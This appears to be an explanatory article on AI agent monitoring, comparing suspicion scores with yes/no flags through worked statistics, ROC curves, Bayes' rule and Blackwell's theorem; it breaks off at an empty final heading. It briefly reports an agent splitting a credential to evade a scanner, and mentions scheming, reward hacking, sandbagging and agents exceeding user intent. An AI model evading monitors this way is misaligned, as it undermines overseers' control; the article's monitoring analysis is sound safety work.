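# What is lost when an AI monitor reports a yes/no flag instead of a suspicion score

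## How a monitor turns suspicion into a flag

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads the record of another AI system's behaviour and judges how suspicious it is. Most monitored systems are agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software, often with no person watching. Developers use monitors because people don't have time to read everything the agents do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes how this works at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Monitors read transcripts of the agents' work and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond.

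A monitor can report its judgement to those reviewers as a suspicion score or as a flag. A suspicion score is a number, for instance from 1 to 10, that is higher when the behaviour looks more suspicious. A flag is a yes or no. Anyone with the score can turn it into a flag by picking a cut-off, but the flag alone isn't enough to recover the score. How much that matters depends on what the person or program receiving the report has to decide.

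### One run, from record to verdict

A run is the full record of one task: the user's request, the agent's commands and the output that came back. It is harmful if it contains the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect and benign otherwise, so the label depends on the monitor. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors for scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. A run in which an agent carelessly prints a password would be benign for a scheming monitor but harmful for one that looks for leaked credentials.

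Apollo Research tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour and builds monitors. For its 2026 paper *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, it inserted failures into genuine coding sessions and had 16 language models grade the results. In one run, the agent's job was to fix a bug and write tests. It went on to run a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data and incurred charges.

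The monitor first reads the run, or as much of it as its designers allow. Apollo's monitors received the whole record and a scoring guide. Storf and colleagues removed the agent's private reasoning beforehand because it may be illegible, may misstate why the agent acted, or may not exist in future models.

The monitor then gives a score. Apollo's scale measures severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm to the organisation). Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the pipeline run a 2. It identified the violation but gave it little weight because the bug fix was correct and the system was internal. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave it a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 a 7. Apollo's reference score was 8, though its researchers also thought 7 was defensible. The reference score came from a more elaborate pipeline of language models that had information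 about the inserted failure, so it is a careful but not definitive assessment.

These disagreements are about calibration, which is how well a score matches the actual probability or severity of harm. A monitor can rank runs perfectly without being calibrated, for example if it scores every run two points too low. Apollo points out that correct ranking is enough for finding the worst 50 runs, but a rule that sends every run scoring above 8 to review needs accurate scores.

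Scores also differ in what they measure. Apollo's score measures how bad the behaviour was. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker trusted models to watch stronger untrusted ones, scores each run by how likely it is to deserve a human's attention. An obvious but trivial breach could score low on Apollo's scale and high on the other.

The monitor then flags any run that scores at or above a threshold. Apollo gives 7 as an example. With that threshold, three of the seven models above would flag the pipeline run and four would not. The model that scored it 6 and the model that scored it 2 would both report the same "no".

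A monitor can also produce a flag without any visible score if its prompt asks only whether the run is dangerous. The boundary then depends on how the question is worded and how the model interprets it. Apollo notes that the builder of a yes/no monitor sets the boundary, while a monitor that reports scores lets the user set it. When one company sells monitoring to another, the builder and the user are different people with different tolerance for risk.

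Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign runs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, or at best leaves them where they were. *Back to Basics* sets out a common way to choose. The operator first fixes the highest tolerable false positive rate, α, on the ground that human time is scarce, and then uses benign runs to find the cut-off q that respects it. With s for the score, the best monitor is the one that maximises

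Pr(s > q | harmful) subject to Pr(s > q | benign) ≤ α.

The first expression is the true positive rate, and the second is the false positive rate. The procedure needs only benign runs to set the cut-off, which is convenient because operators have many benign runs and few confirmed harmful ones.

In the last step, a person or an automated system acts on the flag. A reviewer may open the run and confirm the problem, or release it as a false alarm. But GovAI observes that later filters can discard a flagged run before anyone reviews it. It also notes that Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human. The monitor's true positive rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of attacks that people see through it.

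### Blocking monitors and batch monitors

The time available for the decision varies widely. A blocking monitor judges each action before it happens, while a batch monitor grades finished runs, often many at once, after the actions have taken effect. Storf and colleagues divide batch monitoring into asynchronous monitoring, which flags completed tasks for human review, and offline analysis of historical logs.

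Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a widely used monitor that can block its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent used to ask the user's permission before running commands or changing files, and that users approved 93% of the requests, often without much attention. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. Harmless operations such as reading files skip the classifier. For the rest, it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

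The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only a yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it allows go ahead. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons at length before deciding. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, and the two stages together had a rate of 0.4%. These rates are per action, whereas most batch monitors count whole runs. Adding the second stage also increased the share of harmful actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% across 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The exact figure is uncertain with a sample of 52, but the miss rate also rose on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

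When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A false alarm therefore usually means that the agent has to make one more attempt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that this arrangement now applies to everyone on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans who has not chosen otherwise.

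Given the classifier's verdict, the program that executes the command can only run it or refuse. Someone using a batch monitor's output can read the worst runs first, set some aside for a second monitor, or look for patterns across hundreds of runs. Apollo Research's first reason for using a severity scale is that a user with a large batch wants to find the most interesting failures, and a graded score helps more with that than a yes or no. Its *From Research to Product* also contrasts 1–10 scoring of whole runs with yes/no prompts in real time.

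Some systems fall between the two. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a long session while it runs. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI wanted the monitor to see the whole sequence because single steps could look innocent. After a scanner caught one agent using an access credential, the agent split the credential into two fragments and reassembled them later so that the scanner would not detect it.

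OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a longer chain for training and testing its most capable models. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a language model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the full sequence of activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The chain refines the suspicion over several stages before turning it into a yes or no.

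### An invented example

Suppose a batch monitor grades 10,100 runs, 10,000 benign and 100 harmful, on a scale from 1 to 5. The counts below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Suspicion score | Benign runs | Harmful runs | All runs | Output with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 10 | 8,010 | No flag |
| 2 | 1,500 | 15 | 1,515 | No flag |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 420 | Flag |
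| 4 | 90 | 25 | 115 | Flag |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 40 | Flag |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 575 flags |

With a threshold of 3, the monitor flags 575 runs. These are 75 of the 100 harmful runs, a true positive rate of 75%, and 500 of the 10,000 benign runs, a false positive rate of 5%. An operator who followed the method in *Back to Basics* and tolerated false alarms on 5% of benign runs would get the same flags, because also flagging the runs that scored 2 would raise the false positive rate to 20%.

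The invented monitor does a little worse than the best real monitors did in a comparable test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built a collection of agent runs called MALT, including 2,690 that people checked by hand. The harmful runs show reward hacking, where the agent games the task's scoring, or sandbagging, where it underperforms on purpose. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the harmful runs. METR cautions that many of its examples came from agents told to misbehave and are often obvious, so monitors could well catch a smaller share of subtler misconduct.

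Although the false positive rate is only 5%, 500 of the 575 flags are false alarms because the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful, is just under 1%. If half of the runs were harmful, the same detection and false positive rates would make about 94% of the flags correct, instead of 13%. Test collections often have such a mixture. Storf and colleagues split theirs evenly between scheming and benign runs, though they expected scheming to be rare in practice, and METR warns that the frequencies in MALT are a poor guide to how common the behaviours are.

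The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a monitor's evidence separately from the base rate. It is the rate at which a given output occurs on harmful runs divided by the rate at which it occurs on benign ones. For the flag in the example, it is 75% divided by 5%, or 15. Each of the five scores has its own likelihood ratio, and the ratios for the three scores that raise the flag differ widely.

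Moving the threshold changes both rates. A threshold of 4 gives a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 1%, and a threshold of 5 gives 30% and 0.1%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves across all scores. A yes/no flag gives only one point between the two ends of the curve. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful run scores higher than a random benign one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The best monitors on MALT reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

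Much of that area lies at false positive rates that no operator would accept, so researchers often report a partial AUROC, which covers only low false positive rates and is usually rescaled. Storf and colleagues measure the area up to a false positive rate of 20% and divide it by 0.2, so that a perfect monitor still scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1.

What an operator will accept depends largely on the review budget, which is the number or share of runs that people or a more expensive monitor can examine further. METR judges simple monitors useful where there is capacity to check some false positives by hand, and sees much room for improvement where there is not. In the example, a team that can read 575 runs will read every flagged one and find 75 harmful runs, whatever order they arrive in. A team that can read only 200 has to leave most of the flagged runs unread, and the flags give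 it no basis for choosing among them. A program that blocks actions needs only the flag, because it either allows an action or stops it.

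## What a single threshold removes

A single threshold removes the order of the runs on each side of it, the strength of the evidence against each run, and the probability that each run is harmful. A ranked list without numbers would show which run to open first, but even the top run might be almost certainly benign. Likelihood ratios would add the strength of the evidence, but the reader would also need the base rate to calculate the probability of harm.

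### Order, strength and probability

In the invented example, the 75 harmful and 500 benign flagged runs make 37,500 pairs of one harmful and one benign run. The harmful run scores higher in 66% of the pairs, lower in 6%, and the same in 28%, whereas with only the flag, every pair is tied.

The flag also removes the ranking of runs below the threshold. Of the 25 harmful runs the flag misses, 15 are among the 1,515 runs that scored 2, and 10 are among the 8,010 that scored 1. Someone spot-checking unflagged runs would find harm about eight times as often among the 2s as among the 1s, but can't tell the two groups apart from the flag alone.

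Bayes' rule connects the likelihood ratio to the probability of harm. It gives the probability of each label once the score s is known:

P(harmful | s) = P(s | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(s)

P(benign | s) = P(s | benign) × P(benign) / P(s)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(s) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds of harm before anyone sees the monitor's output. In the example they are 100 to 10,000, or 0.01. A score of 5 occurs on 30% of harmful runs and 0.1% of benign ones, so its likelihood ratio is 300. The posterior odds are 0.01 × 300 = 3, or three harmful runs for every benign one, so the probability of harm is 75%. The same calculation for every output gives this table.

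| Output | Share of harmful runs | Share of benign runs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score 1 | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 0.12% |
| Score 2 | 15% | 15% | 1 | 1.0% |
| Score 3 | 20% | 4% | 5 | 4.8% |
| Score 4 | 25% | 0.9% | 27.8 | 21.7% |
| Score 5 | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 75% |
| No flag | 25% | 95% | 0.26 | 0.26% |
| Flag | 75% | 5% | 15 | 13% |

Someone who sees only the flag has to treat every flagged run as 13% likely to be harmful. That estimate is nearly three times too high for a run that scored 3 and nearly six times too low for one that scored 5. A score of 2 is equally common on harmful and benign runs, so it is no evidence either way. But without the score, a run that scored 2 seems slightly safer than it is, because runs that scored 1, which are much less likely to be harmful, also go unflagged.

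Medical tests show the same spread. Ferritin is a blood protein that reflects the body's iron stores. Unbound Medicine's *Odds-Likelihood Ratios* uses data that Guyatt and colleagues published in 1992 to list likelihood ratios for iron deficiency anaemia at six ferritin levels, from 0.08 at the highest to 51.85 at the lowest. A laboratory that reported only whether ferritin was below 45 would give the same result for a likelihood ratio of 1.83, which barely changes the diagnosis, and for one of 51.85, which nearly settles it.

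The likelihood ratios are also slopes on the ROC curve. When the threshold in the example drops from 5 to 4, the true positive rate rises by 25 percentage points and the false positive rate by 0.9 points. The slope of that stretch of the curve is 25 divided by 0.9, or 27.8, which is the likelihood ratio of a score of 4. In *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh derive the equivalent result for tests with continuous values: the likelihood ratio of a single value is the slope of the curve at that point. The flag's ratio of 15 is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner of the plot to the threshold's point, so it averages over the steeper and shallower stretches in between.

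The probability that a run is harmful depends on the base rate as well as the strength of the evidence. Suppose the same monitor moves to a setting where one run in 1,000 is harmful. If harmful and benign runs still look the way they did before, a score of 5 keeps its likelihood ratio of 300, but the probability of harm falls from 75% to 23%. For a run reported only as flagged, it falls from 13% to 1.5%. An operator who has the likelihood ratios can redo this calculation for any base rate, but only if the new runs resemble those used to measure the ratios. Likelihood ratios from obvious misconduct, which makes up much of METR's collection, would exaggerate the evidence against subtler cases.

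The ratios for extreme scores are also harder to estimate than the ratio for the flag. The figure of 300 is based on 10 benign runs that scored 5. Another sample from the same monitor could easily have contained 6 or 15, which would have given a ratio of 500 or 200. The flag's ratio is based on 500 benign runs and would change very little. So an operator with little labelled data might know that a 5 is much worse than a 3 without knowing by how much.

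### How much information the flag keeps

Information theory offers a way to add up these losses over all runs. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For harm H and score S,

I(H; S) = H(H) − H(H | S),

where H(H) is the uncertainty about harm before seeing the score and H(H | S) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a group of runs in which a share p is harmful, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

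In the example, the uncertainty about whether a run is harmful is only 0.0801 bits before the monitor scores it, because 99% of runs are benign. Once the score is known, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain for a run that scored 5 and 0.014 bits for a run that scored 1. The average across all runs is 0.0463 bits, so the score supplies about 0.034 bits of information about harm. The flag leaves an average of 0.0566 bits of uncertainty, so it supplies about 0.024 bits. On this measure, the flag keeps about 70% of the score's information about harm.

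The flag could not have supplied more than the score. The data processing inequality is a theorem that no operation on a signal can increase the signal's information about its source. If F is a flag made by thresholding S, then

I(H; F) ≤ I(H; S).

The two sides are equal only if the score adds no information about harm once the flag is known. That requires the likelihood ratio to be constant above the threshold and constant below it. In the example, the ratios above the threshold are 5, 27.8 and 300, so the flag loses information. The inequality also applies to the score, which is itself a summary of the run. If a monitor overlooks the decisive command in a long record, that evidence is lost before anyone chooses a threshold.

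How much of the score's information survives depends on the threshold. A threshold of 2 would keep 48% of it, a threshold of 4 would keep 73%, and a threshold of 5 would keep 51%. The extreme thresholds keep the least because each groups very different runs together. At 2, the flag covers both runs that are 1% likely to be harmful and runs that are 75% likely. At 5, the runs that scored 4 go unflagged along with thousands of harmless ones.

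### Why an ideal reader never does better with the flag

The statistician David Blackwell compared observations by what a decision-maker gains or loses by using them, which bits don't measure. In his terms, an experiment is any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. Here the unknown state is whether a run is harmful or benign, and the score and the flag are two experiments.

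*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) adopts a demanding definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if every combination of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first, whatever the available actions and their losses. A cautious operator and a tolerant one must therefore both be able to do at least as well with the first experiment as with the second.

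The score meets this standard against any flag made from it, because a person who has the score can work out the flag and do exactly what a person with only the flag would have done. The person with the score can therefore always do at least as well. This is true even if someone adds noise to the flag, for instance by reversing one flag in ten at random, because the person with the score could add the same noise.

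Blackwell also proved the converse. If one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, then adding randomness to the first can reproduce the second. He proved this in 1951 for problems with two possible states, which covers the choice between harmful and benign. With two states, the comparison comes down to errors of the first and second kinds, which for a monitor are false alarms and missed harmful runs. Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of a more general equivalence that Sherman and Stein had established for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and extended it to experiments with infinitely many. QuantEcon's economics lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* restates the theorem for decision-makers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

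Suppose an operator can suspend an agent's access after a suspicious run. Suspension gains one unit if the run was harmful and loses one if it was benign, so it is worthwhile only if harm is more likely than not. With the scores, the operator suspends the agents behind the 40 runs that scored 5, of which 30 are harmful and 10 are benign, for a net gain of 20 units. With only the flag, acting on all 575 flagged runs would gain 75 units and lose 500. The operator does best to suspend nobody, so the monitor provides no benefit for this decision.

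The break-even probability here is 50%. The flag causes a loss whenever the break-even probability is between 4.8% and 75%, because the operator would want to treat some flagged runs differently from others. It also causes a loss between 0.12% and 1.0%, where the operator would want to act on runs scored 2 but not those scored 1. Between 1.0% and 4.8%, the right action changes exactly at the threshold, so the flag is sufficient.

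Two flags from the same score can be impossible to rank. Under Blackwell's condition for experiments with two outcomes, the better flag must have a "yes" that is at least as strong evidence of wrongdoing and a "no" that is at least as strong evidence against it. In the example, moving the threshold from 3 to 4 raises the likelihood ratio of a "yes" from 15 to 55, which strengthens the "yes", but it also raises the likelihood ratio of a "no" from 0.26 to 0.45, which weakens the "no". Neither flag is better for every user, so no single threshold suits everyone. The full score is at least as good as either flag for every user.

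Blackwell also showed that if one experiment can reproduce another in the sense above, it remains at least as informative when each is paired with the same independent observation. An operator who combines a monitor with an independent check therefore still does at least as well with the score as with the flag.

These guarantees assume an ideal reader who knows what each score implies and applies it correctly, which people may not do. They also assume that the flag is computed from the score. If the operator asks a language model "is this run dangerous?" in a separate prompt, the answer isn't computed from the score and could contain evidence that the score lacks. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank the two in that case, and only a test on labelled runs can show which is better.

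### What thresholds have cost researchers

Psychologists and medical researchers have long argued about the same practice, which they call dichotomisation: splitting a graded measurement into two groups. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculates its effect on the correlation r between two variables, assuming that they follow a joint normal distribution, so that each has a bell curve and they are linearly related. Splitting one variable at its mean shrinks the correlation to 0.798r. The share of variance that one variable explains in the other is the square of the correlation, so it falls to about 64% of its original value.

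Cohen expressed this as a loss of data. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a standard significance test has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship. After the split, the chance drops to 57%, the same as if the researcher had thrown away 30 of the 80 cases and left the rest unsplit. A study that needed 84 cases for an 80% chance of detection would need 133 after the split.

The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. At one standard deviation from the mean, the split keeps 44% of the explained variance and is equivalent to discarding 55% of the cases. At 1.5 standard deviations, it keeps only 27% of the explained variance. This matters for monitors because operators set thresholds far from the middle to limit false alarms. A cut at 1.5 standard deviations separates the top 7% of a normal distribution, close to the 5.7% of runs that the invented monitor flags.

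Cohen's percentages still don't transfer directly to monitors, because harm in the example is already a yes/no label and most of the scores cluster at 1 instead of forming a bell curve. Cohen expected somewhat smaller losses in real data, with multipliers 1% to 15% higher than his. He also acknowledged that splitting can raise a correlation when the relationship is extremely uneven, as with a step function, which is flat except for a jump at one point. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because a correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, and a split at the step can improve the fit without adding information. The step is also the case in which the likelihood ratio is constant on each side of the threshold.

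Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006) reached similar conclusions for medical statistics in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*. They cited Lagakos, who found that splitting a normally distributed predictor at its median keeps 65% of the statistical efficiency, close to Cohen's figure. For an exponentially distributed predictor, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones, only 48% remains. Suspicion scores often look more like the exponential distribution, but the 48% figure is also for a median split, and a monitor's threshold is usually much higher than the median.

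Their main example used a trial of 207 patients with a chronic liver disease, 105 of whom died. The researchers predicted survival from age, bilirubin (a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails), treatment and two yes/no findings. When they split age and bilirubin at the median, the model explained 46.5% of the variation in outcomes. That rose to 49.4% when they searched for the best cut-offs instead, and to 60.8% when they didn't split either measurement. They noted that all three figures were slightly too high because they built and tested the models on the same patients.

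In the trial, the treated and untreated groups happened to differ in bilirubin, which distorted the comparison between them. Correcting for bilirubin as a yes/no variable, split at the median, removed only part of the distortion. With no correction for bilirubin or the other predictors, the death rate under treatment appeared to be 0.83 times the rate without it. The median split moved the estimate to 0.76. Four bilirubin groups gave 0.67, eight gave 0.58, and the preferred model with continuous bilirubin gave 0.61.

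Royston and colleagues reported that choosing the cut-off with the most impressive result raises the chance of a false discovery from the usual 5% to between 25% and 50%. In the liver data, the best cut-off for age was 45 when they examined age alone and 65 when they accounted for the other predictors. Similarly, an operator who picks the threshold that looks best on one test collection risks choosing one that is best only for that collection.

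None of them denied that doctors need categories. Royston and colleagues recommended keeping the measurements intact while building a risk score, and grouping patients only at the end, when someone has to decide on treatment. The equivalent for a monitor is to report the score and apply the threshold only when someone has to act on it.

In practice, researchers don't fully compensate for the information they discard. Erik van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell studied 21,435 clinical trials, as van Zwet describes in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026). Two thirds of the trials had a yes/no outcome. These trials were larger on average than those with numerical outcomes, yet their estimates were less precise and fewer of their results were statistically significant. Converting numerical measurements to yes/no cannot explain the whole gap,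 because the comparison is between different trials and some outcomes, such as death, really are yes/no. But van Zwet says that in many cases the researchers had a numerical measurement and converted it.

### Why the loss has no single size

The estimate that a flag keeps 70% of a score's value depends on the measure. For the same monitor and threshold, the flag keeps only about 32% of the score's explained variance. If harmful runs count as 1 and benign runs as 0, the probabilities attached to the five scores explain 28% of the variance in harm, while the two attached to the flag explain 9%. Most of the difference between the measures comes from the 40 runs that scored 5. They supply about half of the score's mutual information but nearly four fifths of its explained variance, and the flag merges them with 535 less suspicious runs.

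The liver trial shows the same disagreement in real data. Using the full measurements instead of splitting them at the median raised explained variation by 31%, but raised the c-index only from 0.778 to 0.814. The c-index is the chance that the model correctly ranks two patients by survival. It is closely related to the AUROC, so a modest difference in AUROC can accompany a large difference in how well the scores predict harm.

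How much information the flag loses also depends on the base rate of harmful runs. With the same monitor and threshold, the flag in the invented example would keep 82% of the score's mutual information, instead of 70%, in a test collection with equal numbers of harmful and benign runs. A developer who measured the loss on a balanced collection would therefore underestimate the loss in ordinary use.

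For a particular decision, a flag can lose anything from none to all of the score's value. The flag was worthless to the operator deciding whether to suspend agents at a break-even probability of 50%, but it would have lost nothing at 3%. A reviewer with a fixed number of hours has a different problem, because the harmful runs that go unread depend on how many runs the reviewer can read in that time.

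## Comparing flags and scores with ROC curves

A monitor's ROC curve depends only on how scores are distributed within the harmful runs and within the benign runs, so it stays the same when the base rate changes. These are the points on the curve for the invented example.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | TPR minus FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (flag nothing) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 30% | 0.299 |
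| 4 | 1% | 55% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 5% | 75% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 20% | 90% | 0.70 |
| 1 (flag everything) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Every monitor's ROC curve includes the two corner points, because any monitor can flag nothing or everything. Only the points between them depend on the monitor, and each comes from a usable threshold. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, notes that a measurement has one fewer usable threshold than it has categories. A monitor with five possible scores therefore has four points between the corners, while a monitor that reports a yes/no flag has one.

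### What lies on the straight lines

Plotting software usually joins the points with straight lines. For a flag with a threshold of 3, one line runs from the bottom left corner to the point at 5% FPR and 75% TPR, and another runs from there to the top right corner. The plot then looks as if the monitor has many settings, although it has only one.

An operator can reach the other points on those lines only by flagging at random. Suppose the operator can tolerate only 100 of the 500 false alarms, which is an FPR of 1%. With only the flags, the operator can keep each one with a probability of one in five. On average that leaves 100 false alarms and 15 harmful runs, a TPR of 15%. With the scores, the operator can raise the threshold to 4 and catch 55 harmful runs with the same number of false alarms. At an FPR of 0.1%, using the scores catches 30% of harmful runs, while keeping flags at random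 catches 1.5%.

An operator who has only flags and wants to catch more than 75% of harmful runs can add unflagged runs at random. Adding about 16% of them raises the FPR to 20% and the TPR to 79%. With scores, the operator can instead lower the threshold to 2, which gives a TPR of 90% at the same FPR.

Few operators would randomize a monitor's decisions, and Muschelli argues that the straight lines give a "false impression" of what a yes/no measurement can do. He discusses drawing a step instead, which stays at zero until the flag's FPR and then jumps to its TPR. On a step plot, the flag in the example has a TPR of zero at any FPR below 5%.

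The score's curve has straight stretches too. To get an FPR between 1% and 5%, the operator has to choose at random among the 420 runs that scored 3. Flagging a random half of them, plus everything that scored higher, gives an FPR of 3% and a TPR of 65%. A finer scale would do better only if the monitor could tell those 420 runs apart.

### A flag's AUROC is its balanced accuracy

With straight lines, the area under a flag's curve has a simple formula. Write t for the TPR and f for the FPR. The area to the left of the flag's point is a triangle of width f and height t. The area to the right is a trapezoid of width 1 − f whose height rises from t to 1. Adding them gives

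AUROC = ft/2 + (1 − f)(t + 1)/2 = (t + 1 − f)/2.

Here t is the share of harmful runs that the flag gets right, and 1 − f is the share of benign runs that it gets right. Their average is called balanced accuracy, so a flag's AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. The flag in the example has an AUROC of (0.75 + 0.95)/2 = 0.85, compared with 0.914 for the score.

Counting pairs gives the same result and shows where the difference comes from. The example contains a million pairs, each with one harmful and one benign run. The flag puts the harmful run higher in 71.25% of them, puts it lower in 1.25% and ties the remaining 27.5%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.85. The score puts the harmful run higher in 85.7% of pairs and lower in 3.0%, and ties only 11.3%. The score gets slightly more pairs wrong than the flag because it ranks many pairs that the flag leaves tied, but it gets far more of those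 right than wrong.

The rule for ties matters much more for a flag than for a fine-grained score. Muschelli ran a yes/no predictor on 169 cases through several statistics packages. Most reported an AUROC of 0.604, but one Stata command reported 0.364 while another Stata command gave 0.604. The lower figure gives no credit for ties, so it is the area under the step plot, t(1 − f). A coin toss gets 0.25 by this measure, so 0.364 is better than chance even though it is below 0.5. A published AUROC for a flag is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they treated ties.

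Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, express the same quantity through Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = TPR − FPR, and balanced accuracy = (J + 1)/2.

On the plot, J is the vertical distance from the flag's point to the diagonal, where random guessing lies. Researchers can calculate it from only yes/no outputs and correct labels, so they can use it for human reviewers as well as for models. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, so it varies less across test collections than ordinary accuracy. On a collection with 1% harmful runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

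Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for a particular job: using a yes/no judge to compare how often different models misbehave. If a share x of a model's runs is harmful, the judge flags a share

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x).

If the true share of runs with misbehavior differs between two models by Δx, the flagged share differs by J × Δx. With the example's J of 0.70, a model that misbehaves 10 percentage points more often gets flagged 7 points more often. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the real difference. Estimating rates this way only requires counting flags over many runs, so there is no need to pick out individual runs.

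Balanced accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing runs for review. In the example, thresholds of 2 and 3 both have a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but the lower one catches 15 more harmful runs and raises 1,500 more false alarms. A threshold of 4 has a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, yet 55 of its 155 flags are correct, a much higher proportion than at either lower threshold. Balanced accuracy gives one percentage point of TPR the same weight as one percentage point of FPR. Here a point of TPR is one run and a point of FPR is 100 runs, so maximising balanced accuracy means accepting up to 100 false alarms for each additional harmful run caught.

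Collot and colleagues describe a case in which two judges assessed 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75, and is the right choice for comparing violation rates. But a team that has to read every flagged response would read 196 with Judge A and 116 with Judge B, and might reasonably prefer Judge B.

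Comparing the AUROC of a flag with that of a score can also mislead. In the example, the score has an AUROC of 0.914 and its own flag has 0.85, but at an FPR of 5% the two catch the same runs. An operator who will only use that threshold gains nothing from the higher AUROC. Suppose a rival monitor gives only a yes/no flag and catches 80% of harmful runs at an FPR of 5%. Its AUROC is 0.875, which is lower than the scoring monitor's, but it catches five more harmful runs at the threshold the operator uses. It is fairer to compare the flag's TPR with the score's TPR at the same FPR.

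### The most that any single flag can achieve

A flag's maximum balanced accuracy depends on how much the distributions of harmful and benign runs differ. Total variation distance (TV) measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For discrete outcomes, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome.

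Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a classical result to monitors that approve or block. If P₀ is the distribution of benign records and P₁ the distribution of harmful ones, then every such monitor satisfies

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV(P₀, P₁)/2.

To prove the limit, let F be the set of records that the monitor flags. The monitor's TPR is P₁(F) and its FPR is P₀(F), so its balanced accuracy is 1/2 + [P₁(F) − P₀(F)]/2. The difference in brackets is at most the total variation distance, which is defined as the largest such difference over all sets. If a monitor makes some of its decisions at random, its balanced accuracy is an average over several sets, so it can't exceed the limit either.

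A monitor reaches the limit by flagging exactly those records that are more likely under P₁ than under P₀, meaning those with a likelihood ratio above 1. It can either flag or not flag records with a ratio of exactly 1.

The same reasoning applies to flags made from a score, using the distributions of scores instead of records. In the example, the shares of harmful and benign runs differ by 0.70 at a score of 1, 0 at 2, 0.16 at 3, 0.241 at 4 and 0.299 at 5. Half the sum of these differences is 0.70, so no flag made from this score can have a balanced accuracy above 0.85. Thresholds of 2 and 3 both reach that limit because a score of 2 has a likelihood ratio of 1. A different monitor might exceed 0.85 on the same runs if it used evidence that this one doesn't.

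The limit doesn't apply to the AUROC of the full score, which is 0.914 in the example. Even the best possible flag based on this score leaves 27.5% of pairs tied. Xu also notes that the result assumes equal base rates and treats the two kinds of error as equally serious. Real monitoring rarely meets either condition, so an operator may have good reason to choose a threshold that falls short of the limit.

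### One judge, read as a verdict and as a probability

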